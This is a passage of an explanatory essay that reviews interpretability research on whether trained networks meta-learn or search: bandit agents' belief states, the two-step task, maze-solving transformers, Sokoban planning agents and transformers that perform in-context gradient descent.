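Real networks never match exactly, so the researchers measured how closely the two agents matched. They gave both agents the same inputs and reduced each agent's memory to the two to four directions in which it varied most. They then trained a small network to predict one agent's state from the other's. The first score was this network's error on new episodes. For the second, they put the predicted state into the agent it was predicted for and compared that agent's output with the other's.

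Both scores were good in almost all tasks when the comparison ran from the trained network to the optimal agent. When it ran the other way, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks had stored more information than they needed, as in the coin example.

### Untrained networks pass part of the test

In the bandit tasks, networks with their random starting weights often matched the optimal agent's states about as well as trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues report this and suspect a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after each different history, so its state preserves the whole history. A 20-pull game with two arms has about a trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible final sets of win and loss counts for the arms. These counts can be computed from the history,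 and the map used to compare the states, which had three hidden layers, was powerful enough to compute them itself.

In the basic bandit, four directions accounted for 96% of the variation in the trained network's memory, but they had accounted for 97% before training. The 96% figure is therefore not good evidence of learned structure either.

A network can contain information it does not use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output depends only on the second. A probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations, would recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet deleting that unit would not change the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that, in trained models, deleting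 features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than deleting features used only by the probe.

Mikulik and colleagues' output comparison partly addresses this difficulty, but how much it helps depends on the direction of the mapping. When mapping from the network to the optimal agent, the network's memory is converted into counts, and the optimal agent uses them to choose an arm. An untrained network fails the comparison because it plays badly. A trained network passes, but so would any network that played well and had recoverable counts in its memory, and the trained network was already known to meet both conditions.

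The test in the opposite direction is more informative. The researchers computed a memory state from the counts alone, put it into the network, and let the network act. If the network acts well, its output must depend on the part of its memory that the counts determine. The match was imperfect in this direction. Some of the mismatch could come from the method, which set the rest of the memory to its average values and so may have put the network in states it never normally reaches.

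*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts and Bolland, 2022) provides stronger evidence that training builds a summary. Its recurrent networks were trained to estimate the value of actions when part of the situation was hidden. As training went on, their memories carried more information about the beliefs that mattered for choosing well and less about other beliefs. The reservoir effect cannot explain this growing selectivity, because a random recording keeps everything.

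The summary is still not a compact belief state. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the simulation test on six kinds of task, including bandits whose payoffs change. Ordinary RL² agents earned close to the maximum in most of them without forming compact beliefs, and the memories of untrained agents again mapped well onto the optimal agent's. When agents had an extra module that learned to predict the next observation and reward, their memories came much closer to true belief states. Training on reward alone seems enough for an agent to play well, but not for it to form compact beliefs.

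Kuo and colleagues also revisited the eleven-arm game in which one low-reward arm identifies the target. Their RL² agent, which lacked the separate input lines that Wang and colleagues had provided, learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information. The most foresighted behaviour reported in 2016 may therefore have depended on how the experimenters presented that information.

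### Agents that receive the answer

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tried to identify what the memory holds by replacing it. Each agent had ten pulls on a two-armed bandit, where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. A normal RL² agent kept its memory throughout. They wiped the memory of a second agent, RL¹, after every pull, but told it which of the two tasks it was in from the second pull on.

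RL¹ and RL² both guessed on the first pull and chose the paying arm on the other nine, so each earned 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 on average. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second. Since RL¹ relied only on the task's identity, Alver and Precup concluded that RL²'s memory must be serving as a belief about that identity.

This does not follow, because 9.5 is the highest expected score in this game, and every competent agent will reach it. An agent only has to stay on an arm after a reward and switch after a failure, and the network could follow that rule from its latest inputs, with no memory at all. After the first pull, the correct belief is a single bit that identifies the arm that pays, which is also the arm to pull next. The experiment therefore does not show whether the network holds a belief, a habit or a stored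 plan.

Noisier arms would distinguish an agent that tracks how far ahead an arm is from one that stores only its favourite arm. Suppose the linked arms of 2016 give a reward 75% and 25% of the time. An agent whose results favour A by one and an agent whose results favour A by three both prefer A, but after one loss on A, the first should be indifferent and the second should stay. An agent that stored only its favourite arm would respond the same way in both cases, so it would get one of them wrong.

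Alver and Precup's view explains some failures that others had reported. For example, an RL² agent trained to make a simulated ant robot walk forward could not make it walk backward. If the agent only infers which training task it faces, it cannot infer a task outside the training set. This fits the evidence from linked and independent arms that these agents identify tasks from training rather than learn new ones.

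### Transformers that almost sample from a posterior

Later work moved from recurrent networks to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. The researchers generated many five-armed bandits and a log of pulls for each, then trained the network to name the best arm from the log. They could train it on the correct answers because they had made the bandits themselves.

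Lee and colleagues did not train DPT to explore, but when they let it collect its own log and drew each pull from its predicted probabilities, it explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. This is because drawing an arm from the network's output is Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, if that output equals the probability that each arm is best. Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence for a network that fits its training distribution exactly, which is the same strong assumption Ortega made.

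In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether actual networks behave this way. They trained DPT and two variants on bandits with normally distributed rewards, on win-or-lose bandits, and on linear bandits, whose arms share a hidden quantity. One variant, GDPT, learned to continue logs of Thompson sampling, and its regret closely followed Thompson sampling's on the bandits with normally distributed rewards.

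They then tested two conditions that any exact posterior sampler must meet. The linked 75/25 arms illustrate both.

- **Same evidence, same choice.** "Win, win, loss" on arm A and "loss, win, win" on arm A both leave A one result ahead. The odds that A is better are 3 to 1 either way, so the agent should pull A with probability 0.75 after both.
- **No predictable drift.** From that point, the next result favours A with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. It would raise the probability of pulling A to 0.9, while the opposite result would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as now. An agent that expects to favour A more after the next pull should favour A more already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

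To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues sorted each log from lowest to highest reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with others that had the same average. All three models changed their choices systematically in every test. To test the second condition, the researchers let the two variants, DPT′ and GDPT, generate imagined pulls and rewards, and checked whether the action probabilities drifted. The probabilities drifted in every test of DPT′ and in 78 of the 80 tests of GDPT.

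The paper's tables give p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰⁰. With 5,000 environments per test, even a slight shift can produce a tiny p-value, but readers can use the test formula to calculate the size of the shift from the p-value. For DPT, the average shift in the first condition ranges from about 0.08 standard deviations, in linear bandits after 25 pulls, to more than 0.53 in the bandits with normally distributed rewards. Sorting 50-pull logs in those bandits gives an average shift of about 0.32. These effects are small to moderate. The standard deviation measures how much the shift varies across environments, so the figures do not convert to percentage points.

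These failures show that the networks are not exact samplers, since an exact sampler would have passed the tests. They do not show how far the networks stray from exact sampling on ordinary logs, because the test logs were unusual. A log with all its low rewards first is unlike almost anything the networks saw in training, and the replacement rewards were more widely scattered than real ones.

The drift test is also unfair to DPT′. That model learned to predict the best arm *and the best arm's reward*, so its imagined rewards for any arm are those expected if that arm were the best. For example, if two win-or-lose arms have unknown rates and one has won its only pull, the correct probability that this arm is better is 0.667. Even with perfect training, DPT′'s imagined rewards would make the average probability after one more pull 0.653. GDPT's failures are stronger evidence because it learned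 from ordinary rewards.

Chen and colleagues also rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the log could not affect them. The models then passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures.

These findings moderately support the claim that the networks run a learning algorithm. A network can run a learning procedure without being an exact Bayesian. The trained networks respond to evidence in nearly the right way across thousands of new tasks, and training makes their memories more selective. But nobody in these studies changed a single stored quantity, such as the number of losses on arm A, and showed that the agent's choices changed as the proposed algorithm predicts. Mikulik and colleagues came closest by implanting states, with mixed success.

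### Whether keeping a belief is a kind of search

The optimal bandit agent that Mikulik and colleagues used as their standard shows how little search good play requires. In theory, the value of pulling an arm is the expected reward now plus the value of the best pull afterwards, given the updated counts, and so on to the end of the game:

Q(arm, counts) = expected value of [reward + γ · max Q(next arm, new counts)],

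where γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count for slightly less. An agent that worked through this formula before each pull would be searching in the full sense of the 2019 definition.

During play, the agent the researchers built only updates its counts and looks up Gittins indices. The researchers did the looking ahead beforehand, when they computed the indices, because working through the formula directly during play would take far too long.

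Finding exact counts in a network's memory would be almost no evidence of search, because an agent that planned each pull and an agent that looked up stored answers would both need those counts.

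## Agents that seem to plan in mazes and gridworlds

Mazes and puzzles are better than bandit tasks for detecting search, because each move changes which moves are possible next. The earliest sign of planning is in the 2016 paper that described the DeepMind bandit agents, and the strongest is in agents that play a box-pushing puzzle.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. A model-free learner keeps a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner looks ahead to where each action tends to lead and values the action accordingly. Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to a recurrent agent they had trained with a model-free algorithm.

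Each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action B does the reverse. One state then gives a reward with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. The experimenters picked the better state at random for each episode of ten trials but never changed the transition probabilities. The right action earns a reward 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and the wrong one 30%.

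The usual test measures the "stay probability", which is how often the agent repeats its first action on the next trial. A model-free learner should respond only to the reward, while a model-based learner should also consider whether the last transition was common or rare.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | tends to stay | tends to stay |
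| Reward after a rare transition | tends to stay | tends to switch |
| No reward after a common transition | tends to switch | tends to switch |
| No reward after a rare transition | tends to switch | tends to stay |

The trained agent's choices matched the last column. An algorithm that does no planning had apparently produced an agent that plans. Adam Scholl cited this result in the 2020 dispute over search.

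### One trial, two explanations

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that an agent can produce this pattern without looking ahead. Suppose the agent chooses B on the first trial, lands in X by a rare transition, and receives a reward. A plain model-free learner would raise the value of B and choose B again.

A planner starts with what the reward says about the two states. X was equally likely to be the better or the worse one, so the probability that it is the better one rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The expected reward in X is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and in Y it is 0.18. The planner then looks ahead from each action:

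value of A = 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66

value of B = 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.34

It switches to A.

Akam and colleagues call their alternative the latent-state agent. It also infers that X is probably the better state, but then applies a fixed habit of choosing A when X is better. It therefore switches to A too, without using the transition probabilities or comparing the two actions. The agent could have learned this habit in training, because A leads to X more often than not in every episode.

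The two explanations agree on every later trial too. The value of A minus the value of B is always half the difference between the expected rewards in X and Y, so a planner always picks the action that usually leads to the state with the higher expected reward, just as the habit does. Akam and colleagues distinguished their simulated planner from their latent-state agent by fitting models to the choices, but the two also tracked rewards differently, one by adjusting a running value for each state and the other by updating a probability. If both track the evidence perfectly, they make identical choices.

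An even simpler agent passes the stay-probability test. It remembers only where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded, and stores one action for each of the four combinations. Training on reward also gives no reason to prefer planning over the better of these two habits, the latent-state agent's. In a simplified task much like the one Wang and colleagues used, that agent earned about as much as the planner, which was rewarded on 65% of trials, compared with 59% for a plain model-free learner.

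Wang and colleagues acknowledged the habit-like explanation in their conclusion, writing that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". The result is good evidence against a plain model-free learner in the network's activations, but it is about as likely under the habit-like explanation as under search.

Occasionally reversing the transition probabilities, so that the common transition becomes the rare one, would separate the explanations. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a neuroscience experiment with such reversals, but the 2016 agent never faced them. With reversals, a stored habit such as "when X is rewarding, choose A" fails about as often as it works, while a planner that notices the change can still choose well.

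### A transformer that marks the route in advance

Wang and colleagues thought that more varied tasks might produce more explicit planning, and they cited earlier recurrent networks trained on random mazes. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained transformers on mazes and examined how the transformers chose their moves.

The network reads a record of someone else's exploration. Each memory token describes one move: the starting state, the action, the resulting state and the reward. A final token gives the agent's current state, and the network has to output the best action. One set of tasks uses an open grid of 25 squares with a reward on one of them. The other uses mazes shaped like a branching tree, with up to 127 states and the reward at the end of a branch. Each task gives the states new codes, so the network has to work out from the moves which states are neighbours.

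The behaviour looks like planning. In new grids, the network did nearly as well as possible after the reward had appeared once in the record. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network still took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

Fang and Rajan first checked for model-free learning, which would require the network to represent the value of its current state. They trained linear readouts to recover that value from the activations. This worked well in the grid, but the readouts recovered straight-line distance to the goal even better than the number of moves, even though the agent cannot move diagonally, so the apparent values were probably a by-product of a map of positions. In the tree mazes, the readouts were reliable only within two or three moves of the reward, although a full route can take twelve moves.

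To plan a path when it chooses an action, the network would have to use its memories of the states between its current state and the goal. Fang and Rajan measured how much each memory token contributed to the chosen action, and found that tokens near the current state or the goal mattered, while those along the way hardly did. The network still chose correctly when they blocked the final item from reading any memory of a given intermediate state.

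The researchers found that the network solves the two tasks differently. In the grid, it gives each state approximate coordinates, computes the angle from the current state to the goal, and moves in that direction. In the tree mazes, the best action is to go back toward the root, except in the six states on the path from the root to the reward. The network seems to mark the memory tokens on this path, starting mainly from the reward and joining moves together. To choose an action, it checks whether its memories of the current state carry the mark. If they do, it reads off the turn to take. Otherwise, it heads for the root.

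The evidence for the marks is fairly good because it includes interventions. In the last layer, the network needed only the marked tokens that mentioned its current state, and its answers got worse when it could read only unmarked ones. The evidence for the angle is weaker. Readouts could recover it, and performance fell when memories near the current state or the goal were blocked in the layer that seems to compute it, but nobody changed the angle itself to see whether the agent turned.

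Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither standard model-free nor standard model-based methods. However, their tests of planning cover only the computation that begins with the current state. That state comes last in the input and the memory tokens have no access to it, so the network marks the route before it has any information about where the agent is. The network works backward from the goal, a familiar planning technique, but does so in advance and stores the result.

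Neither task required comparing options, because a tree has only one direct route between any two points and an agent in an open grid can head straight for the goal. The transformer is therefore better evidence for the algorithm claim than for the search claim. It improves from experience with its weights fixed, and the steps it uses to do so are partly known.

Fang and Rajan's experiment is also weak evidence about what training on reward would produce. They trained the network on the optimal action for each query, so, like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, it learned from correct answers. An agent trained on reward has to discover good routes by acting, and may end up with a different procedure.

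### A puzzle that punishes haste

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The standard research version has four boxes on a ten-by-ten board with walls around the edge. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent network trained on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with a small stack of numbers for each square. At every update, each square's numbers change in response to those of its neighbours. The most successful version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

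After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels at the basic difficulty. Two networks with planning built into their design solved 84% and 56%. But a large ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, solved 96%, so we cannot tell from a high score what kind of computation produced it.

More tellingly, the agent solved more levels when the experimenters showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated this with their own copy of the network and found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Unlike a bandit agent, which improves because each pull brings new information, the Sokoban agent learns nothing new about the level from seeing the same picture again, so the improvement must come from further computation.

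Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects because they did not want to rule out a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Their results therefore could not settle whether the agent searches, and the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer depends on that mechanism.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Two groups then looked for plans inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square.

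The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the predicted routes steadily came closer to the agent's later actions.

To check that the network uses this information, they also tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk along a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. They then edited its memory, adding the pattern for "never" on squares of the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route began. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained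 probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed the agent's behaviour over many moves in the way the researchers had predicted. The studies of bandit agents did not include a test like this.

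These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and Quirke's group ran a similar test on 24,000 situations from difficult levels, trying to redirect a box or the agent by editing one square. Editing the box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% counting success in any of the three other directions. The edits often failed where they would have trapped a box. Editing the agent's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan consists mainly of box movements. The plan also reaches far ahead, since the probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

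The same group studied why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. The circles mostly come early in a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during them than during other steps. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles to give itself more time to plan.

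### From a plan to a search

An agent can hold a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of plans but no sign that the network assigned a value to each one. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not correlate with how much work A*, a conventional search algorithm, needed to solve the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues thought the process resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, but their evidence that the agent evaluates plans was a set of examples where it dropped a blocked route for a better one.

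*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, gives a more detailed account by reading parts of the algorithm directly from the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 maps of the board, called channels, and 59 of them store routes. For instance, a high number on a square of the "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers stopped the 59 route channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route channels.

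The network builds its routes in stages:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. Where two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers survives.

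To test the last stage, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared in the network's memory at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connected the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also checked their understanding of the second stage by multiplying the extending weights by 1.4. The network had trained only on small boards, but with this change it solved a level on a forty-by-forty board. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, contained the same kinds of weights.

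Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The network fits the search half of the 2019 definition well because it holds competing routes at the same time, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. This also weakens the group's earlier, tentative conclusion that the network does not search.

The other half requires an explicitly represented objective, which the network meets less clearly. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, which amounts to a rough score for each route. But the researchers found nothing that adds up the reward a whole plan would earn. The numbers along a route don't reflect its length, although the agent loses points for every step. The network tends to choose the shorter route only because it usually finishes planning that one first, and the researchers were able to use this to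 make it take the longer of two routes. The agent still usually takes short routes, so the missing step penalty does not give it a separate goal, unlike the gridworld agents that do pursue the wrong goal.

This network is much stronger evidence for search than any of the bandit results. A network that only reacted to the board, or that stored a move for each familiar position, would not need to contain two competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. The network may still not count as an optimizer under a definition that requires a full internal scoring of plans.

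### Planning without learning

The Sokoban agents plan within a level but do not meta-learn. They can see the whole board from the start, and the rules and rewards are the same in every level, so they have no hidden facts about the task to discover. They use memory to continue an unfinished computation from one step to the next, rather than to accumulate evidence as a bandit agent does. They therefore support the search claim in a small system but don't provide evidence about the algorithm claim. Fang and Rajan's transformer, by contrast, learns from its context but, as far as anyone has found, does not compare plans.

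Work from 2026 adds to the evidence that repeated computation makes planning possible in such agents. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents with two and four layers. Probes found less complete plans in the two-layer agent at first, but it caught up within a few moves, as expected if it continued the same plan from step to step. In *Looped Actor* (2026), an agent that runs its layers repeatedly before each move solved more Sokoban levels than DRC(3,3). It also beat a comparison network with the same computing budget by a wide margin in tasks where most moves require planning several steps ahead, but the two performed about equally well in other tasks.

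It is less clear how readily planning appears in other agents and environments. DRC has no built-in planning procedure, as Guez and colleagues stress, but its design suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has a place for every square, and a single update can pass information from a square to its neighbours, which is what extending a route requires. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

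## Small transformers that fit a line by gradient descent

The Sokoban agents search for routes. In the result that people most often call mesa-optimization in transformers, a network searches for a line that fits a few data points in its prompt. After being trained by gradient descent, the network seems to run a few steps of gradient descent itself, on its activations, whenever it reads a new prompt. If large language models do the same, they contain learned optimizers in at least one sense of the term.

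### Regression inside a prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic set-up, in which a transformer reads prompts made only of numbers. For each prompt, the researchers drew 20 random weights and several random inputs, each a list of 20 numbers. They calculated the answer to an input by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching weight and adding the results. The network read several inputs with their answers and had to predict the answer to a new input. Because the weights changed with every prompt, the network could predict well only by working them out, or something equivalent, from the examples. This training is a form of meta-learning that uses prediction errors instead of rewards.

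Least squares, the usual method for such problems, picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With no noise in the answers, it finds the true weights after 20 examples. Garg and colleagues scaled errors so that always guessing zero gives an error of 1. Their 12-layer transformer, from the GPT-2 family, had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

They also tested the network on prompts unlike those in training. In one test, each of the 20 numbers had the same sign in all the examples but could have either sign in the new input, so the new input was usually far from anything in the prompt. The errors rose to 0.062 and 0.004 but were still low, and a network that copied the answers of similar examples would have done much worse. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the network did about as well as least squares for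 roughly ten examples and then stopped improving. It had evidently learned a fairly general method of regression, but like the bandit agents' methods, the method was still fitted to its training distribution.

These results are good evidence that the network runs an algorithm, since no stored table could cover so many possible prompts. They don't show which algorithm it runs.

### How one layer can take one gradient step

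*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a candidate mechanism for in-context learning. A transformer holds its input as a row of tokens, each a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a match score between each token and the others, then adds to each token a weighted sum of information from the others, with more weight on better matches. A standard transformer uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald's group left out softmax and used the raw scores as weights, a design called linear attention.

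The construction is easiest to follow with one number per input. Suppose the answers follow y = wx and the learner starts with the guess w = 0. Its total squared error on the examples, halved for convenience, is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient of this error is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ, which at w = 0 equals −Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ. A gradient step of size η goes in the opposite direction, so the new weight is η Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ, and the prediction for a new input q is

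η Σᵢ xᵢ yᵢ q.

A single layer of linear attention can produce the same expression. Each example is a token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the new input is a token (q, 0). With suitable weights, the layer computes a match score xᵢq between the new input and each example, multiplies it by yᵢ, sums over the examples, and multiplies the total by η. It then adds the result, η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢq, to the 0 in the new input's token.

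For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum of the products is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives a weight of 1.0 and a prediction of 3.0 for a new input of 3. Both points lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer is 6.

A second layer can take a second gradient descent step because the first layer also changes the examples. The first layer subtracts from each answer the part that the new weight accounts for, and the second layer fits what remains.

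| | First example | Second example | Implied weight | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each further layer halves the distance to the true weight. The implied weight appears in the table for the reader's benefit, since the network never stores it and changes only the data. (The example uses the total error. The 2022 paper averages the error over the examples, so with two points it would need a step size of 0.2 to get the same numbers.)

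A construction like this proves that a transformer with suitable weights can take gradient steps. It is very weak evidence that any trained transformer does, because constructions also exist for other algorithms, and only training can show which one a network learns. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives one construction for a gradient step and another for ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights toward zero. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a way for linear attention to approximate the exact least-squares formula. There is also a version of the gradient-step construction for policy gradient.

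### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples and ten numbers per input. They compared it with one gradient step, using a step size tuned for the lowest error. The two made nearly the same predictions on 10,000 new problems. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched weights constructed to perform the gradient step, and a layer with the average of the two sets worked just as well.

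The most telling test used larger inputs than those in training. The tuned step size is then too large, so gradient descent overshoots and its error rises steeply. The trained layer's error rose in the same way. If the two had agreed only because both were accurate, their errors would probably not have risen in the same way.

So the layer does compute a gradient step, but it could hardly have learned anything else. With one number per input, it can output only q multiplied by some mixture of three sums: Σxᵢ², Σxᵢyᵢ and Σyᵢ². If upward and downward slopes are equally likely, the first and last sums carry no information about which way the line slopes. The best layer therefore uses only Σxᵢyᵢ, and training only has to set the step size. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a general version of this for one linear attention layer. According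 to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and others showed that the optimum is a preconditioned step, meaning one rescaled to suit the typical spread of the inputs. The experiment confirms that training reaches the optimum, but it is little evidence of what a less constrained network would do.

Von Oswald's group also trained deeper networks, some that applied one linear layer twice and others with five separate layers. Both kinds outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps, so they were not running plain gradient descent. The researchers then found a variant, called GD++, that matched the networks much better. Before each step, GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits every direction.

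The five-layer version of GD++ has ten adjustable numbers, and when these were tuned, its predictions almost exactly matched the network's, including on unfamiliar problems. But averaging its weights with the network's no longer worked, even after the simple correction for scale. The researchers also turned to GD++ after plain gradient descent failed to fit, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance. Still, I would be surprised if ten numbers reproduced the behaviour of a five-layer network outside its training range by luck. I count this as moderate evidence that the deeper linear networks run some form of gradient descent.

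Networks with standard softmax attention fitted the account less well, even after small changes to the architecture. Akyürek and colleagues studied full transformers of this kind, with up to 16 layers, and found that the algorithm that described them best changed with their depth. The worked example shows how the candidates differ. All of them start from the sum 10:

- One gradient step multiplies it by a fixed step size, here 0.1, and gets 1.0.
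- Least squares divides it by Σxᵢ², which is 5, and gets the true weight of 2.
- Ridge regression divides it by 5 plus a constant. With a constant of 1 it gets 1.67.

One-layer transformers behaved most like a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Transformers with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more most like least squares. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the large networks behaved like ridge regression with the constant that Bayesian theory gives for that amount of noise. Garg's 12-layer network also did more than take one gradient step from zero. It did far better than a simple method that estimates the weights by averaging the products of inputs and answers, which amounts to such a step.

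Many gradient steps and a direct formula end at the same answer, so agreement with least squares does not show which procedure the network uses. Akyürek's group therefore trained probes on the activations. In a 16-layer network, the probes could recover the sum of products (the 10 in the example) from about layer 7 and the fitted weights from about layer 12. That order is equally consistent with a gradient method and a direct formula. Here too, the network may not use what the probes recover.

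Some evidence also counts against a close match with any textbook method. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 work on adversarial attacks, which change the examples in ways chosen to cause a large error. Attacks that worked on one regression transformer transferred poorly to classical algorithms, and even to transformers trained from a different random start. If the networks were all running least squares, the same attacks should have worked on all of them.

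### An objective about the prompt

In these experiments, the researchers trained the networks explicitly to do regression from examples, whereas language models learn only to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer to how language models learn by training transformers on sequences of number lists to predict the next list. In the simplest case, a random linear rule turned each list into the next, with some noise, and every sequence had its own rule.

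In the trained networks, the first layer copied each item next to the one before it, creating pairs of the form "this was followed by that". Later layers then fitted a linear rule to the pairs. A single linear layer, given ready-made pairs, again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In six-layer linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy.

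They also compared standard seven-layer transformers with seven steps of an algorithm they had constructed. As the prompt grew longer, the errors of both fell along almost the same curve. They had tuned the algorithm to predict well, without reference to the transformer, so this comparison avoids one weakness of the GD++ result, but it still covers only accuracy.

The 2023 paper calls the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". It cites Hubinger and colleagues for the term and offers its networks as a toy model of what they described. How well the networks meet the 2019 definition depends on whether they perform a search and whether they explicitly represent an objective, since the definition requires both.

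Whether these transformers meet the search half of the definition is arguable. Ordinary gradient descent is a search, and a network that takes several gradient steps in its activations is doing a small-scale version of it. A single step from a fixed starting point is harder to call a search, since it is just a sum of products.

The case that the network has an objective is weaker, because the network never computes the error it reduces. Its trained weights encode a formula for the direction of improvement, and researchers can work out from that formula which error is being reduced.

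What matters most for safety is the content of the objective. Here it is the squared error of a small linear model on the items already in the prompt:

L(Φ) = ½ Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

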